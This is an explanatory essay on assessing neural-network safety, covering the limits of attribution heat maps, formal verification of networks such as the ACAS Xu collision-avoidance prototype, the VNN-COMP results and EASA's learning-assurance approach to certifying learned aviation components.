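Tossing a coin gives exactly 1. The theorem shows that the two properties alone do not guarantee anything better than guessing, but not that attributions are useless for every real network. It assumes that the models can take many shapes, as ordinary neural networks can, and that the reference includes values outside the range of changes she cares about. It does not apply to simple linear models.

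Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested real networks on eight public datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, did much better than guessing on some tables of data, but none did on images. However, the image tests were about individual pixels, while a person reading a heat map looks at whole regions. The results therefore do not show that Acme's engineers would fail to notice a highlighted lamp.

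They propose stating the question exactly and then querying the model many times. In their example, ten pixels of an X-ray contain a watermark, and the assessor wants to know whether changing them by 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 queries would detect such a response more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a watermark but not for every pixel in a photograph. The assessor also has to suspect the watermark before testing for it.

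### When a correct explanation misleads

An explanation can describe a model's computation correctly and still suggest the wrong conclusion about safety. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a case, in which a model uses features that improve its prediction although they contain no information about the answer.

One of their examples translates easily to the X11. A heat sensor reads the miner's warmth plus the warmth of the rock behind him. A second sensor reads the rock alone. Let m be 1 if a miner is present and 0 if not, and let r be the warmth of the rock. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first:

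(m + r) − r = m

If a miner is present and r is 3, integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives the first sensor a share of 4 and the second a share of −3. The second sensor gets a large share even though the rock's warmth has nothing to do with the miner. An assessor might conclude that the model confuses warm rock with people, when it is actually removing the rock's effect. A heat map that highlights the lamp behind a miner could likewise mean that the network is correcting for the lighting.

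Editing the data may not show whether a model has a fault. If an engineer changes only the second reading, the output changes, which seems to confirm the fault. But in a real mine, warmer rock raises both readings and the output stays the same. Acme should therefore switch the real lamp on and off as well as erase it from the picture.

Haufe and colleagues show that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to such features. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they still consider this a fundamental limitation, although newer methods avoid it under stated conditions.

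### Explanations chosen to look good

Even a manufacturer who falsifies nothing can mislead an assessor by choosing which explanation method to report. If six methods each have an independent 50 per cent chance of revealing a fault, at least one will miss it 98 per cent of the time. A manufacturer who tries all six and submits only the cleanest heat map may sincerely believe that the others were noisy.

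People can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that attacks on LIME and SHAP can conceal a model's bias, so that the explanation looks acceptable while the model relies on something else. Haufe and colleagues warn that a provider who has to justify a decision can exploit the disagreement between methods to give almost any explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an attack that alters an input so that the heat map changes completely while the output stays the same.

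An assessor can't detect all this by inspecting the submitted pictures more carefully. She needs the network itself and needs to know which methods the manufacturer tried and rejected.

### Would better explanations help?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build understandable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. Using understandable models is the most direct answer to the problem of local explanations. If a model consists of ten readable rules, those rules cover every input, and an assessor can examine all of them instead of one heat map at a time.

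Whether this works depends on the inputs. As with Landgrebe's logical rules, a rule about people in a picture still needs something to recognise them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to let readers trace its decisions to patches of the picture. Its maps passed the 2018 randomisation test. An assessor would know which patch mattered, but not what the network recognised there. Readable formulas can also mislead. The heat-sensor model has only two weights, but nobody can interpret them without knowing how the rock affects both sensors.

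Others hope to measure faithfulness. The usual tests remove features from the input and measure how much the output falls. Suppose Acme's network gives an output of 0.9 when it detects a vest, a helmet or both, and 0.1 when it detects neither. For a picture that shows both, an explanation names only the vest. If the engineers remove only the helmet, the output stays at 0.9, so the explanation gets a perfect score for "sufficiency". If they remove only the vest, the output also stays at 0.9, so the same explanation gets the worst score for "comprehensiveness". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such conflicts as a practical problem for developers and auditors.

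*DocXEval* (2026) found similar conflicts when it compared measures of faithfulness on models that read documents. Some measures correlated moderately with one another, at about 0.5 to 0.65, but two did not correlate with the rest. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) advises against using faithfulness as the only criterion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises heat maps directly for one faithfulness score and also measures how that score changes with the way pixels are removed. A high score is weaker evidence that an explanation is right when the method has been tuned to that score.

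Uncertainty estimates would help with a different problem, which is that a result may be imprecise or due to luck. SHAP estimates its values from samples, so it could report a range for each value, and an assessor would know not to rely on a value with a wide range. She could also run the method on 20 copies of the network with random weights. The chance of the real network giving a stronger result than all 20 by luck would be 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. But Acme could compute the lamp's share of 0.6 with perfect precision and still not know whether a brighter lamp raises or lowers the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes uncertainty in an estimate from evidence that fits several explanations, and recommends reporting all of those explanations.

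Mechanistic methods are more promising because researchers can check their findings by switching off parts of the network. But these checks can mislead researchers when they infer the whole mechanism. In the vest and helmet example, switching off the vest units changes nothing because the helmet units are enough, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network ignores vests. Researchers have seen language models compensate in this way, and exhaustive studies of small networks found many incompatible explanations that all passed the same tests. More varied interventions can rule out some of these explanations, but researchers don't know in advance which interventions they will need.

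### What an assessor could give credit for

An explanation submitted as evidence needs a stated claim, such as "replacing an orange vest with a grey one raises the miss rate by less than one percentage point in the stated lighting conditions". An assessor then knows what to change, what to measure and when the network fails. Haufe and colleagues propose starting from what the user needs to know and turning it into a formal problem before choosing a method. They find existing guidance on testing and certification, including a German pre-standard on explainability, too abstract to give concrete rules for this.

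The method also needs a known error rate. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests explanation methods on models whose behaviour is already known, because without a known answer most measures can only rank the methods. Acme could similarly train some networks to rely on vests and others not to, then ask engineers who don't know which is which to tell them apart using the method. If the engineers identified all 60 of 60 faulty networks, Acme could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the procedure misses fewer than 5 per cent of such faults. The figure would not cover other kinds of fault, and the trial would also have to count false alarms.

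With such figures, an assessor can calculate how much a clean result should lower her estimate that a network is faulty. Suppose she puts the chance that Acme's network relies on vests at 20 per cent, and the method raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of sound networks. A clean result lowers her estimate to 3 per cent if the method detects 90 per cent of faulty networks, but only to 16 per cent if it detects 40 per cent. If the method gives the same results for faulty and sound networks, as the gradient maps of the dog photographs nearly did, her estimate stays at 20 per cent.

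Someone else must be able to reproduce the result. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that researchers use such different reference pictures, datasets and thresholds that nobody can reliably compare methods across papers. Acme would have to record these choices along with the software version, the number of samples and the exact network. Some of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed also wanted developers to document each method's assumptions.

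Finally, the assessor or an independent laboratory should generate the explanations. It should fix the method and the pass criterion in advance, choose pictures that Acme has not seen, and apply the method to the version of the model that Acme will install in the X11. Many methods require access to the model's weights, which the manufacturer may regard as a trade secret.

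## What can formal verification prove about a neural network?

Before anyone can verify a network formally, someone has to state a property, which consists of a set of inputs X and a condition on the output f(x):

for every x in X, f(x) meets the condition

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, looks for an input in X that breaks the condition. It may find one, called a counterexample, or prove that none exists. Often it runs out of time before doing either.

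### A proof for two units

This network is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Units like h₁ and h₂, known as ReLUs, pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Suppose y must never exceed 3. Testing can't prove that it never will, because there are infinitely many inputs.

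The method that needs the least computation calculates each unit's range from the ranges of its inputs. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement. It is weak because the method calculates the two ranges separately, even though the units share their inputs. Since h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, they cannot both reach 2 at once.

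A ReLU is active when the sum inside it is positive. Once the verifier assumes which units are active, y becomes a simple formula. Two units give four cases:

| Active units | Formula for y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Only h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Only h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, which is below the required limit and proves the requirement. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so n units can have 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check.

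Modern verifiers avoid most of these cases. One technique is to put a straight line above each unit. If a sum s lies between −2 and 2, then max(0, s) is never more than 1 + s/2. Adding the lines for both units gives

y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 = 2 + x₁ ≤ 3

Here x₂ cancels out because the lines are written in terms of the inputs that the units share. This proves y ≤ 3 without checking cases separately, but it doesn't prove y ≤ 2.

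When the lines are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits on one unit, treating "active" and "inactive" as separate problems, and computes new bounds for each. It drops any problem where the new bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. Bounds can also show that a unit is always active or always inactive, so it needs no split. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums are always positive, so both units are active and only one of the four cases can occur.

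Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program is often fast in practice because it delays splitting. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, and splits on the unit only after repairing it five times. After the program had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often settled the rest. When an early choice causes a contradiction, the program also goes straight back to that choice.

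The researchers compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours per property. Two well-known general solvers, Z3 and CVC4, solved none of them, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### An aircraft that turns into danger

Katz and colleagues tested their program on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The designers originally computed a table of the best manoeuvres, but it took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. The prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks of 300 units each, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

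Each network receives five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, called the intruder. It scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically.

The researchers checked ten properties. For instance, they proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower. The program proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours, with 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.

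Some properties turned out to be false. One counterexample showed a network giving different advice from the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers intended to retrain the network. Another property failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, and whoever wrote the property had not allowed for that.

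All ten properties concern a single run of a network, but an aircraft can receive sensible advice at one moment and still collide later. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran therefore analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They generously assumed perfect sensors, ideal turns, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

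The method works backwards from near mid-air collisions, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For each of these states, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the positions in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to that state. It then repeats the step from the positions it kept. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to a near collision.

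Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of network runs finite. They first used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which divided the dangerous states into about 1.27 million pieces. The method usually found a near collision within a minute. When they replayed these cases without rounding, the original system failed too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back.

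With finer rounding, they did prove safety for fast aircraft (1,000 to 1,200 feet per second). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It holds only for the system with rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a near collision in the original system.

Random simulation would probably have missed that fault. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft started at different altitudes. They found an average of 0.07 near collisions per batch, all with the protected aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or slower. Because they sampled all speeds and directions evenly, these figures do not estimate the danger in real traffic. But the results show that a system can pass a very large simulation and still have a fault that a verifier finds in a minute.

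### What the best tools can solve

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent.

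"Solved" includes counterexamples, which made up 1,182 of those answers. These are the winner's results on some of the problem sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft equipment | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
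| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The ACAS Xu problems took hours in 2017. Three tools have since solved all 186, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

How hard a network is to verify depends on the type of calculation it performs and the size of the input set in the property, not only on the network's size. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner solved all the VGGNet16 problems. There were only 18 of these, so the result is weak evidence of what the tools could prove for other networks of that size. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

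The overall 94 per cent depends on which problems people submit. Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately simple tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries straight-line bounds without any splitting, and it solved 46 per cent. The proposers of one harder set of 60 problems deliberately included some that α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve after 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

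### Can an assessor trust the verifier?

The competition has no answer key for most problems. A tool gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the judges can expose a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but it is hard to interpret because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problem sets, and no tool found a counterexample for the vision transformers that could have exposed a mistake.

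Strong tools also give incorrect answers. The judges counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The count includes counterexamples that a tool claimed but failed to back up, so not all of these were false proofs. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect answers. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

An assessor who receives a proof from Acme would therefore want to check it with a program other than the one that produced it. In the long term, the organisers want to require verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. This checker can be much simpler than a verifier, and an assessor could review it as ordinary software.

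Rounding is another source of error. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. Many proofs assume that the network calculates exactly, but Acme's computer rounds the network's results. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic in the verifier itself to make it faster. They measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they say this does not guarantee a correct answer.

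The organisers of VNN-COMP found that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one computer and invalid on another. They fixed the software versions used for judging, which makes the verdicts repeatable but does not show which result is correct. Some tools account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor. A safety margin also helps. If y must stay below 3 and the proof shows y ≤ 2, rounding errors of a millionth do not affect the conclusion.

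### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

For ACAS Xu, engineers could write down what they wanted because distance, speed and direction are numbers. Acme wants to prove something like this:

for every picture x that shows a miner within five metres, the network outputs "stop"

A verifier cannot check this property until someone defines mathematically which combinations of pixels show a miner. The same is true of "pedestrian" for a self-driving car. If Acme had a formula that picked out exactly the right pictures, it could use the formula instead of the network.

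Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. A person labels one picture x, and the verifier tries to prove that the network's answer is the same for every picture x′ that differs from it by at most δ in each pixel:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i, then answer(x′) = answer(x)

Katz and colleagues tried this on one ACAS Xu network, changing its five inputs instead of pixels. Around one point, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the network's advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could. Proofs take longer when they cover larger changes. At another point, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

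For the X11's camera, a small δ covers sensor noise and slight changes in brightness, but not a miner taking one step to the left, which changes many pixels by a large amount. If Acme proved robustness for 3,000 pictures, the network's answer would be proven constant only in a small region around each one, and most pictures the camera could take would lie outside those regions. Robustness also doesn't make an answer correct, since a network that always outputs "no miner" is perfectly robust.

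One set of problems in VNN-COMP combines two networks. The first generates camera pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with a few more inputs that vary the scene, and the second evaluates the picture. The verifier analyses both as one large network with only five inputs, so the property can refer to the distance instead of to pixels. The winner solved 20 of these 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But a proof of this kind covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Acme's generator might never produce a miner covered in coal dust, and finding out whether it can would take the same kind of testing that the proof was meant to replace.

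### What a proof can replace in aviation

Aviation already has rules for using proofs about conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to the software guidance DO-178C, allows developers to meet some objectives with a formal proof instead of a review or a test. A proof about the ground spoilers, for example, could cover all eight combinations of conditions, while the strictest coverage rule requires tests of only four. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a proof of something that may be false.

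Collins Aerospace (2019), an aircraft equipment supplier, said in a slide presentation that formal methods could eliminate "some, but not all" testing. Some tests have to remain because a proof about a program does not show that the aircraft's computer runs it properly. The company said the real reason to use formal methods is to save money, since they automate tedious reviews and find mistakes before they become expensive to correct.

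Collins then worked with EASA to study whether proofs could play a similar role for learned components. Their joint report of April 2023, ForMuLA, covers machine learning in general but concentrates on neural networks. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the report aimed to identify opportunities to use formal methods in the design assurance of such systems. On its release, EASA explained that the report addresses objectives in the agency's learning assurance framework on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model.

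A trained model is stable if small changes in its inputs cause only small changes in its output. Verifiers can check this kind of property. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data lead to a similar model. This is harder to prove, because a proof about one trained network doesn't cover the networks that retraining would produce.

The report's example was a network that estimates how much longer a piece of aircraft equipment will last. Wear and sensor readings are numbers, so engineers can specify, for instance, how far the estimate may change when one reading is slightly off. VNN-COMP included 62 problems of this kind about remaining equipment life, and seven tools solved all of them. The 17 counterexamples among the answers are also useful because each gives engineers an exact input on which the network violates the specified property.

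According to EASA's later summary, ForMuLA identified formal methods as efficient means to meet certification objectives. Collins Aerospace (2023) more carefully described them as "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of key objectives, since the report did not approve any product. Collins had a commercial interest, and the same slides present the project as a way to position the company as a technology leader. The result is encouraging for networks that read a few hundred sensor values, but it does not solve the problem of defining a person in a picture.

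### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to far more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that such systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as today's infrastructure and should have to meet standards at least as strict. Above certain thresholds of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

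The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within the model. Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example. The world model is a set of equations for two aircraft, the specification is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, and the verifier is the backward search.

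Critics see the main difficulty in the proof's assumptions about the world. The proof for fast aircraft applies to real flights only if they behave like the model, in which the intruder never turns. Bak and Tran could have allowed turns, but that would have made the proof harder or led to more near collisions. For an AI that gives medical advice or manages a power grid, the model would have to describe how patients or operators react, and nobody has equations for that. Supporters answer that a model can include uncertainty and that the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. But someone then has to justify the probabilities, which again requires showing that a very rare event is rare enough.

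Critics also doubt that anyone can write the specification. A rule like "never come within 500 feet" is easy to state, but "do no harm" is harder, because "harm" is much harder to define than "pedestrian". A narrow specification is easier to write and to prove, but it leaves out every danger its writers didn't think of.

The size of the models is another obstacle. Llama 3.3 70B, the language model in the AuditBench experiments, has 70 billion parameters, almost a million times as many as the vision transformers that the VNN-COMP winner had so much trouble verifying in 2026. Instead of verifying such a model directly, supporters could use it to help people write a small controller together with a proof. A simple program could then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the model. An AI tool helped to produce Vibecheck, one of the best verifiers, in two months, which makes part of this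 plan more plausible. But Vibecheck competed on properties that other people had already written, so its success does not show that AI can supply a good world model or specification.

For now, the proposal is most convincing for controllers with a few numerical inputs and well-understood physics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the research could feasibly produce systems that have guarantees and remain competitive with those that don't. The competition results do not refute this, but they come from networks and properties far simpler than those the proposal is meant for.

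### Using proofs and explanations together

A verifier can check whether an explanation holds across a set of inputs. Suppose an engineer makes a gradient map of the two-unit network at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.3. The gradient for x₂ is zero, so she might conclude that x₂ doesn't matter. If she states this as a property with x₁ fixed at 1, a verifier can prove that y is 2 for every allowed x₂, so the explanation holds for that whole set. If she claims that x₂ doesn't matter for any x₁, the verifier will find a counterexample. At x₁ = 0.2, for instance, y is 0.4 when x₂ is 0 and 0.7 when x₂ is 0.5.

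The same approach could replace the many queries that Bilodeau and colleagues proposed for the watermark on an X-ray. Verification is much easier when only the watermark's pixels can vary than when the whole picture can. The proof would apply only to that X-ray, so an assessor would have to repeat it for others.

Explanations, in turn, can suggest which properties are worth proving. If heat maps lead Acme to suspect that its network relies on orange vests, an engineer can mark the vest in a picture and use the verifier to try to prove that the network detects the miner whatever colour those pixels are. She doesn't need to define "miner", because she can see one in the picture. As with tests, an unfaithful heat map could only waste her time.

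Explanations are also useful after a verifier has found a fault. In one near collision that Bak and Tran found, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the aircraft met. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the system's own aircraft, and the angle giving its direction jumped from −π to π, although its position had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. To test this, engineers could replace the angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump, then retrain the networks and run the verifier again.

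## How would aviation approve a learned component?

Even after engineers repair a collision-avoidance network and prove that it now works, an aviation authority must approve it before it can fly on a certified aircraft. No authority has finished writing the rules for approving such networks. EASA has published a detailed plan in a concept paper on "Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications" (Issue 2, March 2024), which it presents as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance.

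EASA reports in its AI roadmap that some certification projects already apply these papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements an authority writes when its ordinary rules do not cover a new feature. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, drew up a special condition based on EASA's framework because it found the existing rules for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

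In a 2021 draft quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA argued that assurance should shift to the data and the learning, and that the main challenge is to guarantee that a model trained on a sample will perform well on data it has never seen. Its answer was "learning assurance", a set of planned actions to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. EASA wanted to open the "AI black box" only "as much as practicable".

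### A camera that looks for runways

EASA developed the method with Daedalean, a Swiss company, using a visual landing aid as the example. A neural network finds the runway in each picture from a forward-facing camera. Ordinary software then calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, and the pilot sees the result on a display. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), an essential finding of EASA and Daedalean's first project was a "W-shaped" development process.

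Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, with one side going down from requirements to code and the other going up through the tests. A learned component needs two Vs. The first leads from the data to a trained and verified model, and the second leads from that model to a verified installation on the aircraft's computer.

The developer begins by defining the network's operational design domain. For the landing aid, this might be paved runways at least 800 metres long, in daylight, with visibility above five kilometres, seen from no more than four kilometres away. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this definition as central to learning assurance, together with the concept of operations and the operational domain of the whole system. The network's domain is more detailed than the whole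 system's, and might include the angle of the sun because glare affects a camera.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's newest concept paper, explains that EASA uses these domains as a "proxy" for traceability. An auditor checks whether the approach was within the declared conditions instead of tracing an output to a line of code. I think this is a much weaker check, because it shows only that the developer claims to have covered the case, not why the software did what it did.

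The data have to represent that domain. Suppose the developer describes it by six conditions, such as distance, sun angle and runway surface, and divides each into five ranges. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A hundred pictures of each would take more than 1.5 million pictures, and some combinations rarely occur. The developer therefore has to argue that certain combinations matter less or that simulated pictures can fill the gaps. EASA also expects the developer to record where the data came from, check the labels, and keep the training and test data independent. Pictures from one approach look much alike, so the developer should keep each approach, and preferably each airport, entirely in one set.

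During training, the developer records the design of the network, the settings, the software versions and the reasons for choosing them. The next step is to verify the trained model, which includes showing how well it generalises to new pictures. Statistics offers a limit on the difference between the error rate in a sample and the true error rate. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is higher by at most

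√((ln N + 3) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent pictures in the sample and N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million training pictures, the formula gives about 3.3. This means that the true error rate could be up to 330 percentage points higher than the rate in training, which is no information at all.

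The same formula gives a useful limit for pictures that played no part in training. The developer has already chosen one network before testing, so N is 1 and ln N is 0. With 10,000 independent test pictures, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. Researchers have found tighter limits than the first, but the comparison shows why a developer must never let test pictures leak into training. In EASA's research project on approving machine learning, researchers studied such guarantees, along with representative data and the robustness of models and learning algorithms. EASA reports that they also turned the W-shaped process into a practical development pipeline.

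The developer then has to move the network to the aircraft. Engineers often train on large graphics processors and then compress the weights, for example from 32 bits to 8, to fit a smaller computer. Compression slightly changes the calculation, so the developer has to compare the outputs before and after. The program that runs the network is conventional software, so DO-178C can still apply to it.

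Finally, the developer tests the installed network on data that nobody used to build it, and someone independent reviews how the team handled the data and the training. The evidence from all the steps is a mixture:

| Step | What the developer shows | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the network must find runways | Process |
| Data | Sources, labels, coverage of the domain, separation of the sets | Process |
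| Training | Design, settings, versions and reasons | Process |
| Verification of the trained model | Error rates and robustness | Product, but only for the model before installation |
| Implementation | How engineers converted the model, and how its outputs changed | Process for the conversion, product for the comparison |
| Verification on independent data | Test results from the installed network, and the independent review | Product for the results, process for the review |

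EASA's plan is therefore more than a process audit, since passing it requires measuring the network's performance. But assessors need the data records to interpret those measurements. If all the test pictures come from Swiss airports in summer, an excellent score is little evidence that the network will work on a snowy runway in Norway, and an assessor can discover this limitation only from the records.

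### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA distinguishes development explainability, which is for the people who build, certify or investigate a system, from operational explainability, which is for the people who use it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* points out that complete transparency about a deep neural network would be useless to a pilot in mid-flight.

For the first group, EASA wants the developer to identify who needs explanations, what they need them for and which methods will provide them. Daedalean's engineers might use heat maps to check that the network relies on the runway instead of the lake beside it. The developer also has to build in an indication of the network's confidence, along with monitors that check whether the inputs and outputs are within specified limits.

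Another objective requires the system to record the data needed after a flight to explain its behaviour and its interactions with the user, and the developer to provide a way to retrieve that data. If the landing aid guides an aircraft towards a taxiway, investigators will want to run the same version of the network on the same pictures. If the camera takes ten 2-megabyte pictures a second, a ten-minute approach takes up 12 gigabytes. Saving only the network's outputs would take far less space, but investigators could then learn that the network mistook the taxiway for a runway without being able to find out why.

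These monitors and recordings avoid most of the problems with explanation methods. An assessor can test whether a recorder stores the pictures or whether a monitor raises an alarm in fog, and neither test needs a faithful heat map. EASA's "explainability" therefore covers much that machine-learning researchers would call monitoring or logging. This makes the requirement easier to meet, but a developer could satisfy much of it and still be unable to explain how the network recognises a runway.

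Operational explanations have to be clear, sufficiently detailed for the user and available in time. Users should also be able to ask for more. How much they need depends on how much they delegate. EASA's Level 1 covers assistance to people and Level 2 covers cooperation and collaboration with them. Each has two sublevels, and a landing aid could in principle belong to any of the four:

| Level | What the landing aid might do | What the pilot needs to know |
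|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Outline the runway on a display | Whether the system is working and how certain it is |
| 1B, help with a decision | Recommend breaking off the approach | The reason, such as a vehicle on the runway |
| 2A, cooperation | Fly the approach while the pilot supervises | What it will do next, early enough to override it |
| 2B, collaboration | Agree on a new plan with the pilot when conditions change | What it is trying to achieve, what it assumes and why it prefers one plan |

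At Level 1A, a pilot can check the outline by looking out of the window, but at Level 2B she may have to judge a plan based on information she has not seen, and may have time for only a short explanation. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

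A plausible but wrong explanation may make over-trust worse. EASA asks developers to ensure that explanations for users are valid, which again raises the problem of measuring faithfulness. This is manageable when the explanation is a fact that another sensor can check, such as "vehicle on the runway". But if a system explains its output with a heat map, the pilot has no time to check it against another explanation method.

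Developers are already advertising AI tools that explain their reasoning to pilots. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition, designed to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker says that the software should let the crew trace its reasoning and that the pilot still makes the decisions.

Pilots' representatives want more than EASA asks for. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association objects to systems whose "inputs, processing, and decision-making cannot be understood or tracked". Taken literally, this objection would rule out the landing aid, because nobody can follow the network's processing in a way that explains its decision. EASA asks for explanations that suit the risk and the situation, and accepts that some of a system's internal processing will remain unexplained.

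### Safety measures outside the model

A separate part of EASA's framework covers the risk that remains when learning assurance and explainability are insufficient. The developer has to decide whether that risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, add protection outside the model, such as a monitor that switches the function off, a conventional backup, a limit on where the system may operate or a procedure for the pilot.

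For the landing aid, conventional software could compare the network's result with the runway's position in a navigation database and blank the display if the two disagree. If the network points to the wrong place on one approach in 1,000 and the check catches 99 per cent of these errors, the pilot would see wrong guidance on one approach in 100,000. But if the check also blanks the display on one good approach in 50, there will be about 20 false alarms for each real error, and pilots may start to ignore the system or switch off the check. A test with 300 independent errors, all of which the check catches, would be just enough evidence for the 99 per cent figure.

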